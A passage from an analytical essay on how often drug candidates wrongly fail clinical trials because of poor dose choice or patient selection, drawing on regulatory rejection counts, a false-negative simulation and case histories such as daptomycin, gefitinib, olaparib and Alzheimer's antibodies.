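The review's summary doesn't make it entirely clear whether the 43% of "cases" is a share of the 44 programmes or of the 28 failures, since 19 of 44 and 12 of 28 both round to 43%. Either way, the figure covers Phase 2 programmes at a single company, so it can't be quoted as a share of Phase 3 failures.

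The 43% also counts inadequate tests, whether or not they missed a real effect. If a quarter of the mechanisms in those cases would have worked in a proper test, the missed ones would make up about 11% of all cases. A better dose would not have rescued all of them, because some molecules can't reach their target at any dose that patients tolerate. Rejecting such a drug was correct, even though a different drug might still work through the same mechanism.

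AstraZeneca did a similar review of its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) presents the result as five "R"s that decide whether a project succeeds: the right target, patient, tissue, safety and commercial potential. The list includes patient selection but not dose, although too low a dose can leave too little of the drug in the right tissue and too high a dose can be unsafe.

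The company reorganised its research around this list in 2011. According to *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (2018), the success rate from the choice of a candidate drug to the end of Phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from changes in dose selection, because AstraZeneca improved its modelling of how drug levels relate to effects at the same time as it changed how it chose targets, designed molecules, tested safety and made decisions. The company also started below the industry average, so some recovery was likely anyway. Few drugs chosen in 2012 could have finished Phase 3 by 2016, so the 19% presumably combines the success rates of different drugs at different stages.

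### Doses that changed after approval

Dose changes to approved drugs give some idea of how often companies get the dose wrong. *Lower-dose prescriptions in the post-marketing situation and the influencing factors thereon* (Ogata, Kaneko and Narukawa, 2019) cites a finding that about 20% of new drugs approved in the United States between 1980 and 1999 later had their dose changed. About 80% of these changes were reductions for safety. The paper also cites a count showing that the World Health Organization changed its standard daily dose (the average amount adults take for a drug's main use) for 115 products between 1989 and 2000. About 60% of those changes were downward.

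Ogata and colleagues examined Japanese prescriptions from 2015 for 113 oral drugs. For 27 of the drugs (24%), at least 30% of prescriptions were below the approved dose. These 27 included nine of the 12 cancer drugs studied. One was regorafenib, for which 69% of prescriptions in the larger of two databases were below the standard 160 mg. The 24% probably overstates the share of approved doses that were wrong, because the below-dose prescriptions include those for patients still working up to the full dose and patients with conditions for which the label recommends less.

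Of the 85 drugs that had been through a trial comparing fixed doses, 14 were in the low-dose group, compared with 13 of the 28 that had not. This difference doesn't show that dose-finding trials work, because cancer drugs were much less likely to have had such a trial. Trial history and being a cancer drug overlapped so much that Ogata and colleagues left trial history out of their final analysis.

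We should expect most of these corrections to be reductions, because all of these drugs had won approval. A drug tested at too high a dose may still beat placebo, reach the market and have its dose cut later, whereas one tested at too low a dose is more likely to fail its trials, in which case its dose is never corrected. The corrections therefore don't show that companies rarely choose doses that are too low. Some drugs are approved at too low a dose. *Early phase clinical trials in oncology* gives the example of fulvestrant, a breast cancer drug whose developer chose 250 mg a month after a Phase 2 trial in 19 patients, none of whom received more. That dose turned out to be too low.

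### Refusals since 2020

More recent records are easier to obtain, but they don't separate dose from other causes of failure any better. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* (Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers, 2026) covers 47 applications for new medicines that failed in the European Union between 2021 and 2025. European regulators gave 16 of them a negative opinion, and the companies withdrew the other 31 before an opinion was issued. The regulators objected to the study design in 36 of the 47 cases and to the evidence of efficacy in 33, often to both. Common faults included trials without a comparison group, substitute measures of unproven value and follow-up that was too short.

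Pennings and colleagues did not count dose separately, so failures caused by a poorly chosen dose could be listed under study design, efficacy or safety. They found that regulators objected to the wording of the proposed use in 8 of the 31 withdrawn applications. Companies often asked to sell a drug to a broader group of patients than they had studied. Pennings and colleagues argue that many failures reflect poor development plans and don't necessarily mean that the drug lacks efficacy. They may be right, but they work for a consultancy that advises companies on applications, and their data can't show how many of the 47 drugs would have done better with a better plan.

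The rejection letters that the FDA has published since July 2025 should be a better source because they give the agency's own reasons. The FDA's public database, *Complete Response Letters*, covers both drugs that later won approval and drugs that have not. PRV Watch's *CRL Dashboard* (2025) reports a hand count of 284 letters from the first release. The FDA raised problems with the inspection of manufacturing or testing sites in 166 letters (58%), with clinical evidence in 79 (28%) and with clinical pharmacology in 20 (7%). Companies rely on clinical pharmacology, the study of how the body handles a drug and how the drug affects the body, to set doses.

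The fall from 16% to 7% doesn't show that companies have become better at choosing doses. The 7% isn't a count of dose problems, since some of the 20 letters may concern other questions about how the body processes the drug, and some objections to a dose may be among the 79 clinical ones. The sample is also poorly suited to studying failure because, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Complete Response Letter Database* (2026), the first release contained only letters for drugs that the FDA had since approved. The letters also cover many kinds of application, whereas Sacks and colleagues studied only new active ingredients.

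In September 2025 the FDA added 89 letters for pending or withdrawn applications, and by mid-August 2026 the database held 458 letters. Someone could now count the objections to dose in the letters for drugs that remain unapproved, but no one appears to have done so. Like the work of Sacks and colleagues, even a careful count would miss drugs that were never submitted for approval, because the FDA sends rejection letters only to companies that apply.

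### How many false negatives chance alone would produce

Burt, Button and colleagues (2017) simulated false negatives in *The Burden of the "False-Negatives" in Clinical Development*, since nobody can count them directly. They assumed that 25 of 100 drugs entering Phase 2 are effective. A Phase 2 trial has 50% power, so 12.5 of the effective drugs pass and 12.5 fail. Those that pass must then succeed in two Phase 3 trials with 90% power each, and 81% (0.9 × 0.9) do. That leaves 10.1 effective drugs, with another 2.4 lost in Phase 3. Nearly all of the 75 ineffective drugs fail in Phase 2 or Phase 3.

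Developers in this simulation reject 89.9 drugs, of which 14.9 are effective, so about 17% of the rejections are false negatives. Raising the power of Phase 2 to 80% lowers that share to about 10.5%. The share in each row of the table follows from the inputs that Burt and colleagues chose. They explored the case with only 10 effective drugs to see how it affected profits.

| Effective drugs among 100 | Phase 2 power | Phase 2 false-positive rate | Effective drugs that succeed | Effective drugs rejected | All rejections | False-negative share |
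|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 5% | 10.1 | 14.9 | 89.9 | 17% |
| 25 | 80% | 5% | 16.2 | 8.8 | 83.8 | 10.5% |
| 25 | 95% | 20% | 19.2 | 5.8 | 80.7 | 7% |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 4.1 | 5.9 | 95.9 | 6% |

Burt and colleagues concluded that larger Phase 2 trials would earn back their added cost. Trials with 80% power roughly doubled the cost of Phase 2 but raised profit by 52%, because a larger number of effective drugs reached the market. The advantage shrank when only 10 of the 100 drugs were effective, and the existing small trials did better when the cost per patient was also high.

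These false negatives come entirely from sampling error in small trials. Burt and colleagues mention that a poor dose or the wrong patients can dilute a drug's effect, but they did not model either. As a crude way to add wrong doses to their set-up, suppose developers test a quarter of the effective drugs at doses too low for any trial to detect a benefit. The false-negative share would rise from 17% to only 19%, partly because many of those drugs would have failed by chance anyway. If developers tested every effective drug at doses that low, the share would reach its maximum of 25%, because only 25 of the 100 drugs work.

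Phase 3 looks different, because Phase 2 has already removed most of the useless drugs. In the simulation with 50% power in Phase 2, 16.3 drugs enter Phase 3 and 12.5 of them are effective. Of the 6.1 that fail, 2.4 are effective, so 39% of Phase 3 failures are false negatives. With 80% power in Phase 2, about 50% are. Both percentages are probably too high. In the simulation, 62% of the drugs that enter Phase 3 succeed, but only 46% of the 640 real drugs won approval anywhere, which suggests that more useless drugs get into Phase 3 than Burt and colleagues assumed.

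### Are most Phase 3 failures dose failures?

Researchers who want better dose finding often present poor doses as a major cause of failure. *Dose-finding studies in drug development for rare genetic diseases* describes failure to find a safe and effective dose as "frequently cited as a reason for non-approval of drugs". That description is reasonable if 16% counts as frequent. No count supports the stronger claim that most drugs that fail in Phase 3 fail because of the dose.

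For the stronger version to hold for the 344 failures that Hwang and colleagues found, dose would have to explain more than half of them, or at least 173. Only 254 of the drugs failed for efficacy or safety, so dose would have to explain 68% of those. Among rejected applications with efficacy or safety faults, dose explained 19%. If the same share applied to the 254 drugs, dose would explain 48 failures, or 14% of the total.

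I wouldn't put much weight on the 14%, if only because the two groups of drugs are so different. Companies tend not to apply for approval of a drug tested at a dose too low to show any benefit, so Sacks and colleagues would have missed the worst cases. On the other hand, drugs that fail outright in Phase 3 probably include more that don't work at any dose.

Success rates can't show how many failures poor doses caused either, because different mixtures of bad drugs and bad doses produce the same rate. If 100 drugs enter Phase 3 and 46 succeed, it could be that 57 work and each has the 81% chance of success that Burt and colleagues assumed. Then 11 of the 54 failures would be drugs that work but failed by chance. Or 77 could work, as in the simulation, but with poor doses cutting their average chance of success to 60%. Then 31 of the 54 failures would be drugs that work. About 15 of those would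 have failed by chance even at the right dose, so poor doses would have caused the other 16, or 30% of all the failures.

For dose to explain half of the 54 failures, another 27 drugs would have had to succeed at the right dose, making 73 successes. If each working drug had an 81% chance of succeeding at that dose, about 90 of the 100 drugs entering Phase 3 would have to work. Even if trials at the right dose never missed a working drug, 73 would have to work. This estimate is rough and counts every unapproved drug as having failed its trials, including those that companies dropped for commercial reasons. Still, it suggests that dose is unlikely to explain half of the failures. Dose could plausibly account for anywhere from a few per cent of Phase 3 failures to perhaps a third, and the existing counts don't narrow that range much.

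Even less is known about patient selection. *Drug repurposing*, a systematic review of why companies abandon drugs, found suggestions that some had failed because of the wrong disease, patients or dose. For example, nelivaptan, which researchers tested for depression and anxiety, may have failed because it blocks a receptor that is particularly active during acute stress, while the patients in its trials had chronic conditions. This hypothesis is reasonable, but plausible reasons for a failure are easy to find afterwards, and only a trial in patients under acute stress could confirm it.

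### Why false negatives seldom come to light

Larger trials usually catch a drug that passed Phase 2 by luck, but a drug that failed because of bad luck or a bad dose usually gets no further trial. Burt and colleagues point out that the industry therefore knows much more about its false positives than its false negatives. Laboratory testing has the same problem. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues note in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that compounds wrongly rejected in the laboratory never enter human trials, so researchers can rarely measure how well a laboratory test predicts success in people.

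Drugs that get a second chance can be a misleading sample of those that failed, as the FDA's rejections show. Companies resubmitted 87 of the 151 drugs that the agency had turned down, and 71 of the 87 (82%) won approval. This does not mean that 82% of rejections were mistakes, because companies resubmitted the drugs they expected to succeed, and some had only a manufacturing or labelling problem to fix. Companies did not resubmit the other 64 during the period that Sacks and colleagues studied, and we would have learned most from a second test of those drugs.

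To measure the false-negative share, researchers would need to pick failed drugs at random and retest them at well-chosen doses in suitable patients. No company has a reason to pay for that, and it would be hard to justify giving patients drugs that have already failed without a specific reason to expect a different result. Companies instead retest the few failed drugs that still look promising, perhaps because patients on the highest dose seemed to improve or because a later study showed that too little of the drug had reached its target. Retested drugs should therefore succeed more often than randomly chosen ones would.

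## Drugs that failed or were abandoned and later worked

Retested drugs show how a trial can mistakenly fail a drug that works, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. Our confidence in blaming the dose or the choice of patients depends mostly on how much else changed between the two tests.

### Daptomycin: the same daily dose, taken once

Daptomycin is an antibiotic that kills bacteria by damaging their cell membrane. Eli Lilly discovered it in the 1980s and tested giving it several times a day. In an early trial, two of the five healthy volunteers who received 4 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours developed muscle damage. *Myopathy associated with daptomycin use* reports that their blood levels of CPK, an enzyme that leaks out of injured muscle, reached ten times the upper limit of normal. Lilly suspended its trials in 1991.

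Cubist Pharmaceuticals licensed the drug later in the decade because, according to the Cleveland Clinic, doctors seemed to need new antibiotics against this group of bacteria. Researchers then found that splitting a dog's daily dose into three, given eight hours apart, caused about five times as much muscle degeneration as giving it all at once. *Treatment of gram-positive infections in critically ill patients* reports that muscle damage tracks the drug's lowest level between doses, whereas success against the infection depends on total exposure. A single large dose therefore gives the muscles some hours to recover, with little loss of effect against the bacteria.

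*Lessons Learned From Clinical Trials Using Antimicrobial Peptides (AMPs)* reports that muscle damage was also much rarer and milder in human volunteers when they took the full 8 mg per kilogram once a day. In 2003 the FDA approved daptomycin for serious skin infections at 4 mg per kilogram once daily. The studies before approval included more than 1,400 adults, according to *New dosing brings daptomycin to approval*. In the Phase III trials, daptomycin cured about 83% of the patients whose results could be assessed, and the standard antibiotics cured 84%. CPK rose in only 11 of 534 patients on daptomycin, according to *Daptomycin-Related Rhabdomyolysis Complicated by Severe Hyperkalemia and Acute Kidney Injury*.

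This case has the best-understood cause of all the cases here. The approved dose was half the daily amount that had injured the volunteers, so the Phase III trials alone can't separate the effect of the schedule from that of a smaller total, but the dog study can because it held the daily total constant. Later practice also suggests that the schedule matters. Doctors now often give 8 mg per kilogram or more once a day for severe infections, and *Incidence and risk factors for musculoskeletal adverse effects associated with daptomycin* cites studies in which 0 to 4% of patients developed muscle disease.

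Daptomycin also failed a trial in pneumonia, where it could not match the antibiotic ceftriaxone, and nobody has reversed that result. The main reason for the failure was that surfactant, the film that lines the lungs, inhibits the drug.

### Gemtuzumab ozogamicin: several changes at once

Gemtuzumab ozogamicin is an antibody that carries a poison to CD33, a protein found on most acute myeloid leukaemia cells. In 2000 the FDA granted it accelerated approval, which lets a drug onto the market on early evidence while the company runs a trial to confirm the benefit. The early evidence was a 30% response rate in 142 patients whose leukaemia had returned. They received two doses of 9 mg per square metre of body surface, 14 days apart.

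The confirmatory trial, S0106, added a single gemtuzumab dose of 6 mg per square metre to standard chemotherapy in newly diagnosed patients aged 18 to 60. Among the 595 patients analysed, 69% of those on gemtuzumab went into complete remission, compared with 70% of those on chemotherapy alone. After five years, 46% of the gemtuzumab group and 50% of the chemotherapy group were alive. Side effects during the first round of treatment killed 16 of 292 patients on gemtuzumab and 4 of 294 in the other group. Pfizer, which by then owned the drug, withdrew it from the US market in 2010.

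A French research group was already testing another regimen. Laboratory work had shown that leukaemia cells put new CD33 on their surface within hours of exposure to the antibody, so several small doses might deliver more poison to the cells than one large dose, and do less harm elsewhere. Its trial, ALFA-0701, tested 3 mg per square metre on days 1, 4 and 7 in patients aged 50 to 70. Among 271 patients, the median time before treatment failed, the leukaemia returned or the patient died was 17.3 months with gemtuzumab and 9.5 months without it. A blinded review by outside experts found a smaller but significant gap, 13.6 months against 8.5. Median survival was 27.5 months against 21.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

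The FDA (2017) approved the drug again based on this trial, and noted that the dose, the schedule and the patients had all changed. BioPharm International's *FDA Clears Pfizer's ADC* quotes Richard Pazdur, head of the agency's cancer centre, as saying that the drug's history "underscores the importance of examining alternative dosing". That is fair as general advice, but it's hard to show that gemtuzumab succeeded because of the new dosing.

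The French patients received more gemtuzumab in their first week than the S0106 patients did, 9 mg per square metre against 6, and they received it again in later rounds of chemotherapy. S0106's designers also cut the dose of daunorubicin, one of the two chemotherapy drugs, by a quarter in the gemtuzumab group but not in the control group, so the trial compared gemtuzumab with extra daunorubicin. Unusually few control patients died from treatment, which made gemtuzumab look more dangerous than it had in other trials.

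Two British trials have since compared doses directly. One randomly assigned 788 patients to a single dose of 3 or 6 mg per square metre. Within 60 days, 5% of patients on the lower dose and 9% of those on the higher dose had died. A dangerous blockage of the small veins in the liver affected 0.5% of the lower-dose group and 5.6% of the higher-dose group. Survival at four years was about the same. *Fractionated versus single dose gemtuzumab ozogamicin with determinants of benefit* (Freeman, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes the other trial, which gave 852 older adults either one dose or two doses three days apart. After five years, 24% of those given one dose and 29% of those given two were alive, a difference that could be due to chance, although the second dose did clear more of the leukaemia. So a large single dose does more harm than a small one, but the case for repeated doses is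 unproven.

Another explanation for the 2010 failure is that the benefit is modest and S0106 was too small to detect it. *Addition of gemtuzumab ozogamicin to induction chemotherapy in adult patients* (2014) pooled the records of more than 3,300 patients from five trials, including S0106, and found that gemtuzumab lowered the risk of death by about 10%. With 293 deaths, S0106 had only about a 15% chance of detecting a reduction that small. The benefit was much larger in patients whose leukaemia cells had chromosome changes associated with a good outlook, so the choice of patients also mattered.

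Japan never withdrew the drug. According to *US FDA–accelerated approvals and subsequent withdrawals*, the regimen approved there is still two doses of 9 mg per square metre.

### Fulvestrant: approved at half the best dose

Fulvestrant is a breast cancer drug that blocks and breaks down the oestrogen receptor. Its developer, AstraZeneca, chose the dose after a 19-patient trial. The drug reached the market in 2002 at 250 mg a month, after doing about as well as anastrozole, a standard hormone treatment, in two Phase III trials. Those trials began with a third group on 125 mg, which AstraZeneca closed early because no tumours had shrunk among the first patients. If the company had tested only that dose, fulvestrant might have looked ineffective.

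Even 250 mg was too low for some uses. In a trial of 587 women not yet treated for advanced cancer, the disease progressed after a median of 6.8 months on fulvestrant and 8.3 months on tamoxifen, an older drug. The trial did not show that fulvestrant was no worse than tamoxifen. *Early phase clinical trials in oncology* describes how drug levels and clinical results from the Phase III trials led researchers to suspect that a higher dose would work better.

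AstraZeneca tested that idea in the CONFIRM trial, which randomly assigned 736 women to 250 mg or 500 mg a month, with an extra injection for the 500 mg group two weeks after the first. The median time before their cancer progressed was 6.5 months on 500 mg and 5.5 months on 250 mg. In a later analysis, median survival was 26.4 months on the higher dose and 22.3 on the lower. Side effects were similar, and the FDA approved the higher dose in 2010. In a further trial, FALCON, women who had never had hormone treatment went 16.6 months before progression on 500 mg, compared with 13.8 on anastrozole.

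CONFIRM is the clearest evidence in this section that a dose was wrong, because the two groups differed only in how much fulvestrant they received. It also shows that a wrong dose can have a small effect. Doubling the dose delayed the cancer's progression by about a month, and regulators had approved the lower dose.

### Otelixizumab: a small dose that nobody corrected

Type 1 diabetes develops when the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. Otelixizumab is an antibody meant to stop this by acting on the T cells responsible. In a trial published in 2005, researchers gave 80 newly diagnosed patients either placebo or 48 mg of the drug over six days. For at least 18 months, the treated patients kept producing more of their own insulin and needed less injected insulin than those on placebo. But the drug caused fever and similar reactions, and it temporarily reactivated the Epstein-Barr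 virus, which most people carry without symptoms.

To avoid these effects, the developers, Tolerx and GlaxoSmithKline, cut the total dose for Phase III to 3.1 mg, about a fifteenth of the earlier amount. In the first Phase III trial, DEFEND-1, whose results were reported in 2011, patients tolerated this dose well, but it had no measurable effect. Over a year, insulin production declined by almost the same amount with otelixizumab as with placebo.

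Most specialists blame the dose, and they are probably right. The higher dose had worked in a small randomised trial, and a 15-fold cut is large enough to take a drug from the top of its dose-response curve to the bottom. Results with teplizumab, an antibody that acts on the same target, provide some support. In a trial of 76 people at high risk of type 1 diabetes, it delayed the disease by a median of about two years, and the FDA approved it for that use in 2022. In a later trial of 328 newly diagnosed children and adolescents, it preserved insulin production. But teplizumab is a different molecule, and a larger trial of otelixizumab at 48 mg might also have failed or shown unacceptable side effects. The DEFEND trials were inadequate tests of the drug, and only another large trial could show whether they missed a useful treatment.

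### Xanomeline: a second drug to block the side effects

Xanomeline activates muscarinic receptors, which respond to the chemical messenger acetylcholine. Those in the brain affect thinking and psychosis, but others control the gut, sweat glands and heart. In the 1990s, Lilly tested the drug in a six-month trial with 343 Alzheimer's patients. Patients who stayed in the trial on the highest dose, 225 mg a day, did better than those on placebo in tests of memory and thinking. Xanomeline also reduced hallucinations, delusions and agitation, and higher doses reduced them more.

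However, side effects, mostly nausea, vomiting and other stomach trouble, led 52% of patients on the highest dose to drop out, and about one in eight fainted. Lilly shelved the drug. A small trial published in 2008 then gave 225 mg a day or placebo to 20 people with schizophrenia for four weeks and found that symptoms improved, but this did not solve the problem of side effects.

Karuna Therapeutics licensed xanomeline in 2012 and paired it with trospium, an old bladder drug that blocks the receptors xanomeline activates but hardly enters the brain. Trospium was meant to cancel xanomeline's effects in the rest of the body without changing those in the brain. In healthy volunteers, adding trospium cut the side effects it targeted by nearly half.

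Karuna then ran three five-week trials in people hospitalised with schizophrenia, giving them up to 250 mg of xanomeline a day. All three measured symptoms on a scale from 30 to 210 points.

| Trial | Patients | Improvement on the combination | Improvement on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGENT-1 (Phase II) | 182 | 17.4 points | 5.9 points | 11.6 points |
| EMERGENT-2 (Phase III) | 252 | 21.2 points | 11.6 points | 9.6 points |
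| EMERGENT-3 (Phase III) | 256 | 20.6 points | 12.2 points | 8.4 points |

In EMERGENT-2, 7% of patients taking xanomeline and trospium stopped treatment because of side effects, compared with 6% of those on placebo. The FDA approved the combination for schizophrenia in September 2024.

Trospium probably accounts for much, but not all, of the fall in dropouts from 52% to 7%. The Alzheimer's patients were old and stayed on the drug for six months, whereas the schizophrenia patients were under 65 and took it for five weeks, most of them in hospital. None of Karuna's three trials included a group on xanomeline alone, so they can't show how many patients would have tolerated the drug by itself. The approval is for schizophrenia, not Alzheimer's, so it doesn't settle whether Lilly's 1990s trial missed a worthwhile effect on memory.

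### Gefitinib: a mutation in one patient in eight

Some lung cancers grow because a mutation permanently switches on the epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR), a protein that triggers cell division. AstraZeneca developed gefitinib, which blocks EGFR, before anyone knew about these mutations. In 2003 the FDA gave it accelerated approval because tumours had shrunk in about 10% of patients.

ISEL, the trial meant to confirm gefitinib's benefit, enrolled 1,692 patients whose lung cancer had resisted chemotherapy. Median survival was 5.6 months on gefitinib and 5.1 months on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. In 2005 the FDA restricted the drug to patients who were already benefiting from it.

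Too low a dose was an obvious possible explanation for gefitinib's failure in ISEL. AstraZeneca had used 250 mg a day, roughly a third of the highest dose patients could tolerate. The makers of erlotinib, a very similar drug, had used the highest tolerable dose and extended median survival from 4.7 to 6.7 months in a comparable trial. Another possible explanation was that few patients in ISEL had tumours with EGFR mutations. In 2004 two research teams in Boston had found these mutations in 13 of 14 tumours from patients who had responded dramatically to gefitinib. When researchers later tested 215 tumours from ISEL, only 26 (12%) had one.

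A benefit confined to so few patients is very hard to see in the average. If a drug halves the death rate in the 12% of patients with a mutation and does nothing for anyone else, the death rate in the whole group falls by about 6%. With two patients on the drug for each one on placebo, as in ISEL, a trial would need about 12,000 deaths to have 90% power, compared with about 100 if it enrolled only patients with the mutation.

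In ISEL, people who had never smoked and people of Asian origin lived significantly longer on gefitinib, and both groups often have EGFR mutations. AstraZeneca's next large trial, IPASS, therefore enrolled 1,217 patients in East Asia with adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, who had never smoked or had smoked only lightly. It compared gefitinib with chemotherapy as a first treatment. After a year, the cancer had not progressed in 25% of patients on gefitinib, compared with 7% of those on chemotherapy.

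Researchers knew the mutation status of 437 of these patients. The rate of progression or death on gefitinib was about half the rate on chemotherapy among the 261 patients with a mutation, but almost three times the chemotherapy rate among the 176 without one. Chance rarely produces such opposite results in subgroups, and two Japanese trials that enrolled only patients with mutations confirmed the benefit. European regulators approved gefitinib for such patients in 2009, and the FDA did so in 2015.

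IPASS used the same 250 mg dose as ISEL, so the dose was not the main problem in ISEL. The trials also differed in other ways, since IPASS enrolled newly diagnosed patients and measured progression. Overall survival in IPASS was similar in both groups, probably because many patients who started on chemotherapy later received gefitinib or a similar drug. Even so, this is the strongest case for blaming patient selection, because patients with and without the mutation had opposite results in the same trial.

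### Mepolizumab: different patients and a different outcome

Eosinophils are white blood cells that inflame the airways of only some people with asthma. Mepolizumab is an antibody that blocks interleukin-5, a signal that eosinophils need to develop and survive. GlaxoSmithKline tested monthly doses of 250 or 750 mg in 362 people with moderate asthma, whatever their eosinophil count. In results published in 2007, the drug removed most of the eosinophils from the blood but had no significant effect on the trial's main outcome, how hard patients could breathe out.

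This looked like good evidence against the idea, because the drug had clearly reached its target and had the expected biological effect, yet patients were no better off. But researchers in Leicester, England, and Hamilton, Canada, suspected that eosinophils cause asthma attacks more than they cause everyday narrowing of the airways. They ran two small trials, published in 2009, in patients who had persistent eosinophils in their sputum despite treatment. In the larger trial, with 61 patients, those on mepolizumab averaged 2.0 severe attacks over the year, compared with 3.4 on placebo.

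GlaxoSmithKline followed up with DREAM, a trial of 621 patients who had severe asthma, repeated attacks and signs of eosinophilic inflammation. Doses of 75, 250 and 750 mg reduced attacks by 48%, 39% and 52%. In a second large trial, MENSA, the drug reduced attacks by about half, and the FDA approved it in 2015 at 100 mg every four weeks. The approved dose is less than half the lowest one in the failed trial, so that trial can't have failed because the dose was too low.

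It is less clear how much of the later success came from selecting different patients and how much from measuring a different outcome. In DREAM, mepolizumab barely changed lung function even in patients with eosinophilic asthma, so the 2007 trial might well have failed with the right patients if it had still measured lung function. Patient selection did matter, though. In a combined analysis of DREAM and MENSA, mepolizumab reduced attacks by 52% in patients with at least 150 eosinophils per microlitre of blood and by 70% in those with at least 500.

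### Olaparib: a company that gave up on a positive trial

Cells use proteins made from the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes to repair broken DNA. A tumour that has lost one of these genes depends more heavily on other repair systems, and olaparib disables one of those systems by blocking the enzyme PARP. In 2005 two laboratories showed that cells without working BRCA genes were extremely sensitive to drugs that block PARP.

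AstraZeneca nevertheless tested olaparib in a wider group. Its Phase II trial, Study 19, enrolled 265 women with relapsed ovarian cancer that had responded to chemotherapy, whether or not they had a BRCA mutation. The cancer progressed after a median of 8.4 months on olaparib and 4.8 months on placebo. This was a clear positive result, but an early analysis of survival showed almost no difference. In December 2011 the company announced that it would not take the drug into Phase III for ovarian cancer and wrote off $285 million. It also said it had not found a suitable dose for a new tablet, which it wanted because patients in Study 19 had to swallow 16 capsules a day.

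The company then checked the BRCA status of nearly all the women in the trial. Among the roughly half who had a mutation, the median time to progression was 11.2 months on olaparib and 4.3 months on placebo. Women without a mutation benefited less; their medians were 7.4 and 5.5 months. AstraZeneca restarted development in 2013, a year after Pascal Soriot became chief executive, and solved the tablet problem.

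In 2014 European regulators approved olaparib for BRCA carriers as maintenance treatment, which is meant to keep the cancer away after chemotherapy has worked. The FDA's advisers voted 11 to 2 to wait for a larger trial before allowing that use. The agency instead approved the drug for carriers who had already had at least three rounds of chemotherapy, because tumours shrank in 34% of 137 such patients. Results from the larger trial, SOLO2, came out in 2017. Among its 295 carriers, the median time before the cancer progressed was 19.1 months on olaparib, against 5.5 on placebo.

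Study 19 had already detected a benefit in the whole group, and better patient selection made it larger. The false negative was the company's decision, which rested on immature survival data and a manufacturing problem. Some of the later enthusiasm was also excessive. In 2022 AstraZeneca withdrew olaparib from the use the FDA had approved in 2014, because another trial suggested that heavily treated patients might die sooner on it than on chemotherapy. Olaparib is still used as maintenance treatment for carriers.

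### What prompted the retests

| Drug | Setback | Approval, or new dose | What reopened the question | Who acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daptomycin | 1991 | 2003 | Need for new antibiotics | New owner |
| Gemtuzumab ozogamicin | 2010 | 2017 | Return of CD33 to the cell surface | French academic group |
| Fulvestrant | None | 2010 | Signs that benefit rose with dose | Original company |
| Xanomeline | 1990s | 2024 | Fewer hallucinations in the first trial; the idea of adding trospium | New owner |
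| Gefitinib | 2004 | 2009 (Europe), 2015 (US) | EGFR mutations in patients who responded | Original company |
| Mepolizumab | 2007 | 2015 | Eosinophils in sputum | British and Canadian academics |
| Olaparib | 2011 | 2014 | BRCA status of patients in the first trial | Original company, new chief executive |

In most of these cases, the drug had visibly helped some patients before the retest began. A few lung tumours had shrunk dramatically, and some Alzheimer's patients had stopped hallucinating. A drug given at a dose too low to help anybody provides no such evidence, so companies are least likely to retest the drugs they underdosed most. Mepolizumab comes closest to an exception, since its large trial had shown a biological effect but no clear benefit to patients.

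Reviving a drug took funding as well as a good explanation of why it had failed. *Drug repurposing* reviewed 115 articles on abandoned drugs and found that 42 cited a lack of resources as a barrier to reviving them, 26 cited intellectual property and 20 cited poor access to the original trial data. Development of daptomycin and xanomeline resumed only after smaller companies bought the rights. Gemtuzumab had lucky timing, because the French trial was under way before Pfizer withdrew the drug. Starting the trial after the S0106 results might have been much harder.

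Otelixizumab had a stronger case for another attempt than several of the revived drugs, with an encouraging early trial and an obvious explanation for its failure. But Tolerx closed within months of the DEFEND-1 result. Researchers have since tried intermediate doses in a few dozen patients, but nobody has run another Phase III trial.

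## Drugs that were retested at higher doses and still failed

Some developers have blamed a drug's failure on too low a dose, retested the drug at a higher dose, and seen it fail again. The best-documented cases are antibodies for Alzheimer's disease. These drugs bind amyloid-beta, a protein fragment that clumps into plaques in patients' brains. Their developers believed that amyloid drives the disease and that removing it would slow patients' decline.

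Most of the trials measured decline on the CDR-SB, a dementia scale from 0 to 18 where higher scores are worse. The table shows how much more patients' scores rose on the drug than on placebo, so a negative number favours the drug. The trials lasted 18 to 27 months.

| Antibody and trial | Patients | Highest dose | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gantenerumab, SCarlet RoAD | 797 | 225 mg every 4 weeks | 0.18 (−0.28 to 0.63) |
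| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE I | 985 | 510 mg every 2 weeks | −0.31 (−0.66 to 0.05) |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE II | 980 | 510 mg every 2 weeks | −0.19 (−0.55 to 0.17) |
| Crenezumab, CREAD | 813 | 60 mg/kg every 4 weeks | 0.17 (−0.53 to 0.86) |
| Aducanumab, EMERGE | 1,638 | 10 mg/kg every 4 weeks | −0.39 (−0.69 to −0.09) |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE | 1,647 | 10 mg/kg every 4 weeks | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.33) |
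| Lecanemab, Clarity AD | 1,795 | 10 mg/kg every 2 weeks | −0.45 (−0.67 to −0.23) |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 1,736 | 1,400 mg every 4 weeks | −0.70 (−0.95 to −0.45) |

### Gantenerumab: more plaque removed, little benefit

Roche chose cautious doses for its first large trial of gantenerumab. In a Phase I study of 16 patients, the drug had quickly reduced amyloid, but the higher of two doses caused swelling and tiny bleeds in some patients' brains. The company therefore tested 105 mg and 225 mg every four weeks, both below the equivalent of the higher Phase I dose. Roche stopped the trial for futility after an interim analysis, done when about half of the patients were due to have completed two years, found a 6% chance of success.

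Ostrowitzki, Lasser and colleagues (2017) report in *A phase III randomized trial of gantenerumab in prodromal Alzheimer's disease* that patients on either dose declined slightly faster than those on placebo. They suggest that the doses were too low. Their best evidence was brain scans showing that the 225 mg dose had reduced amyloid by only about 5% and the 105 mg dose had not reduced it at all.

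Their other evidence was weaker. Among 108 patients whom a statistical model predicted would decline quickly, three tests of mental ability showed the slowest decline on 225 mg and the fastest on placebo. The trial's main outcome, the CDR-SB, showed no such pattern, and only 26 of these patients had received 225 mg. Even if a drug does nothing, three groups will fall in the hoped-for order about one time in six. The three tests also measured overlapping abilities in the same people, so they hardly count as three separate findings.

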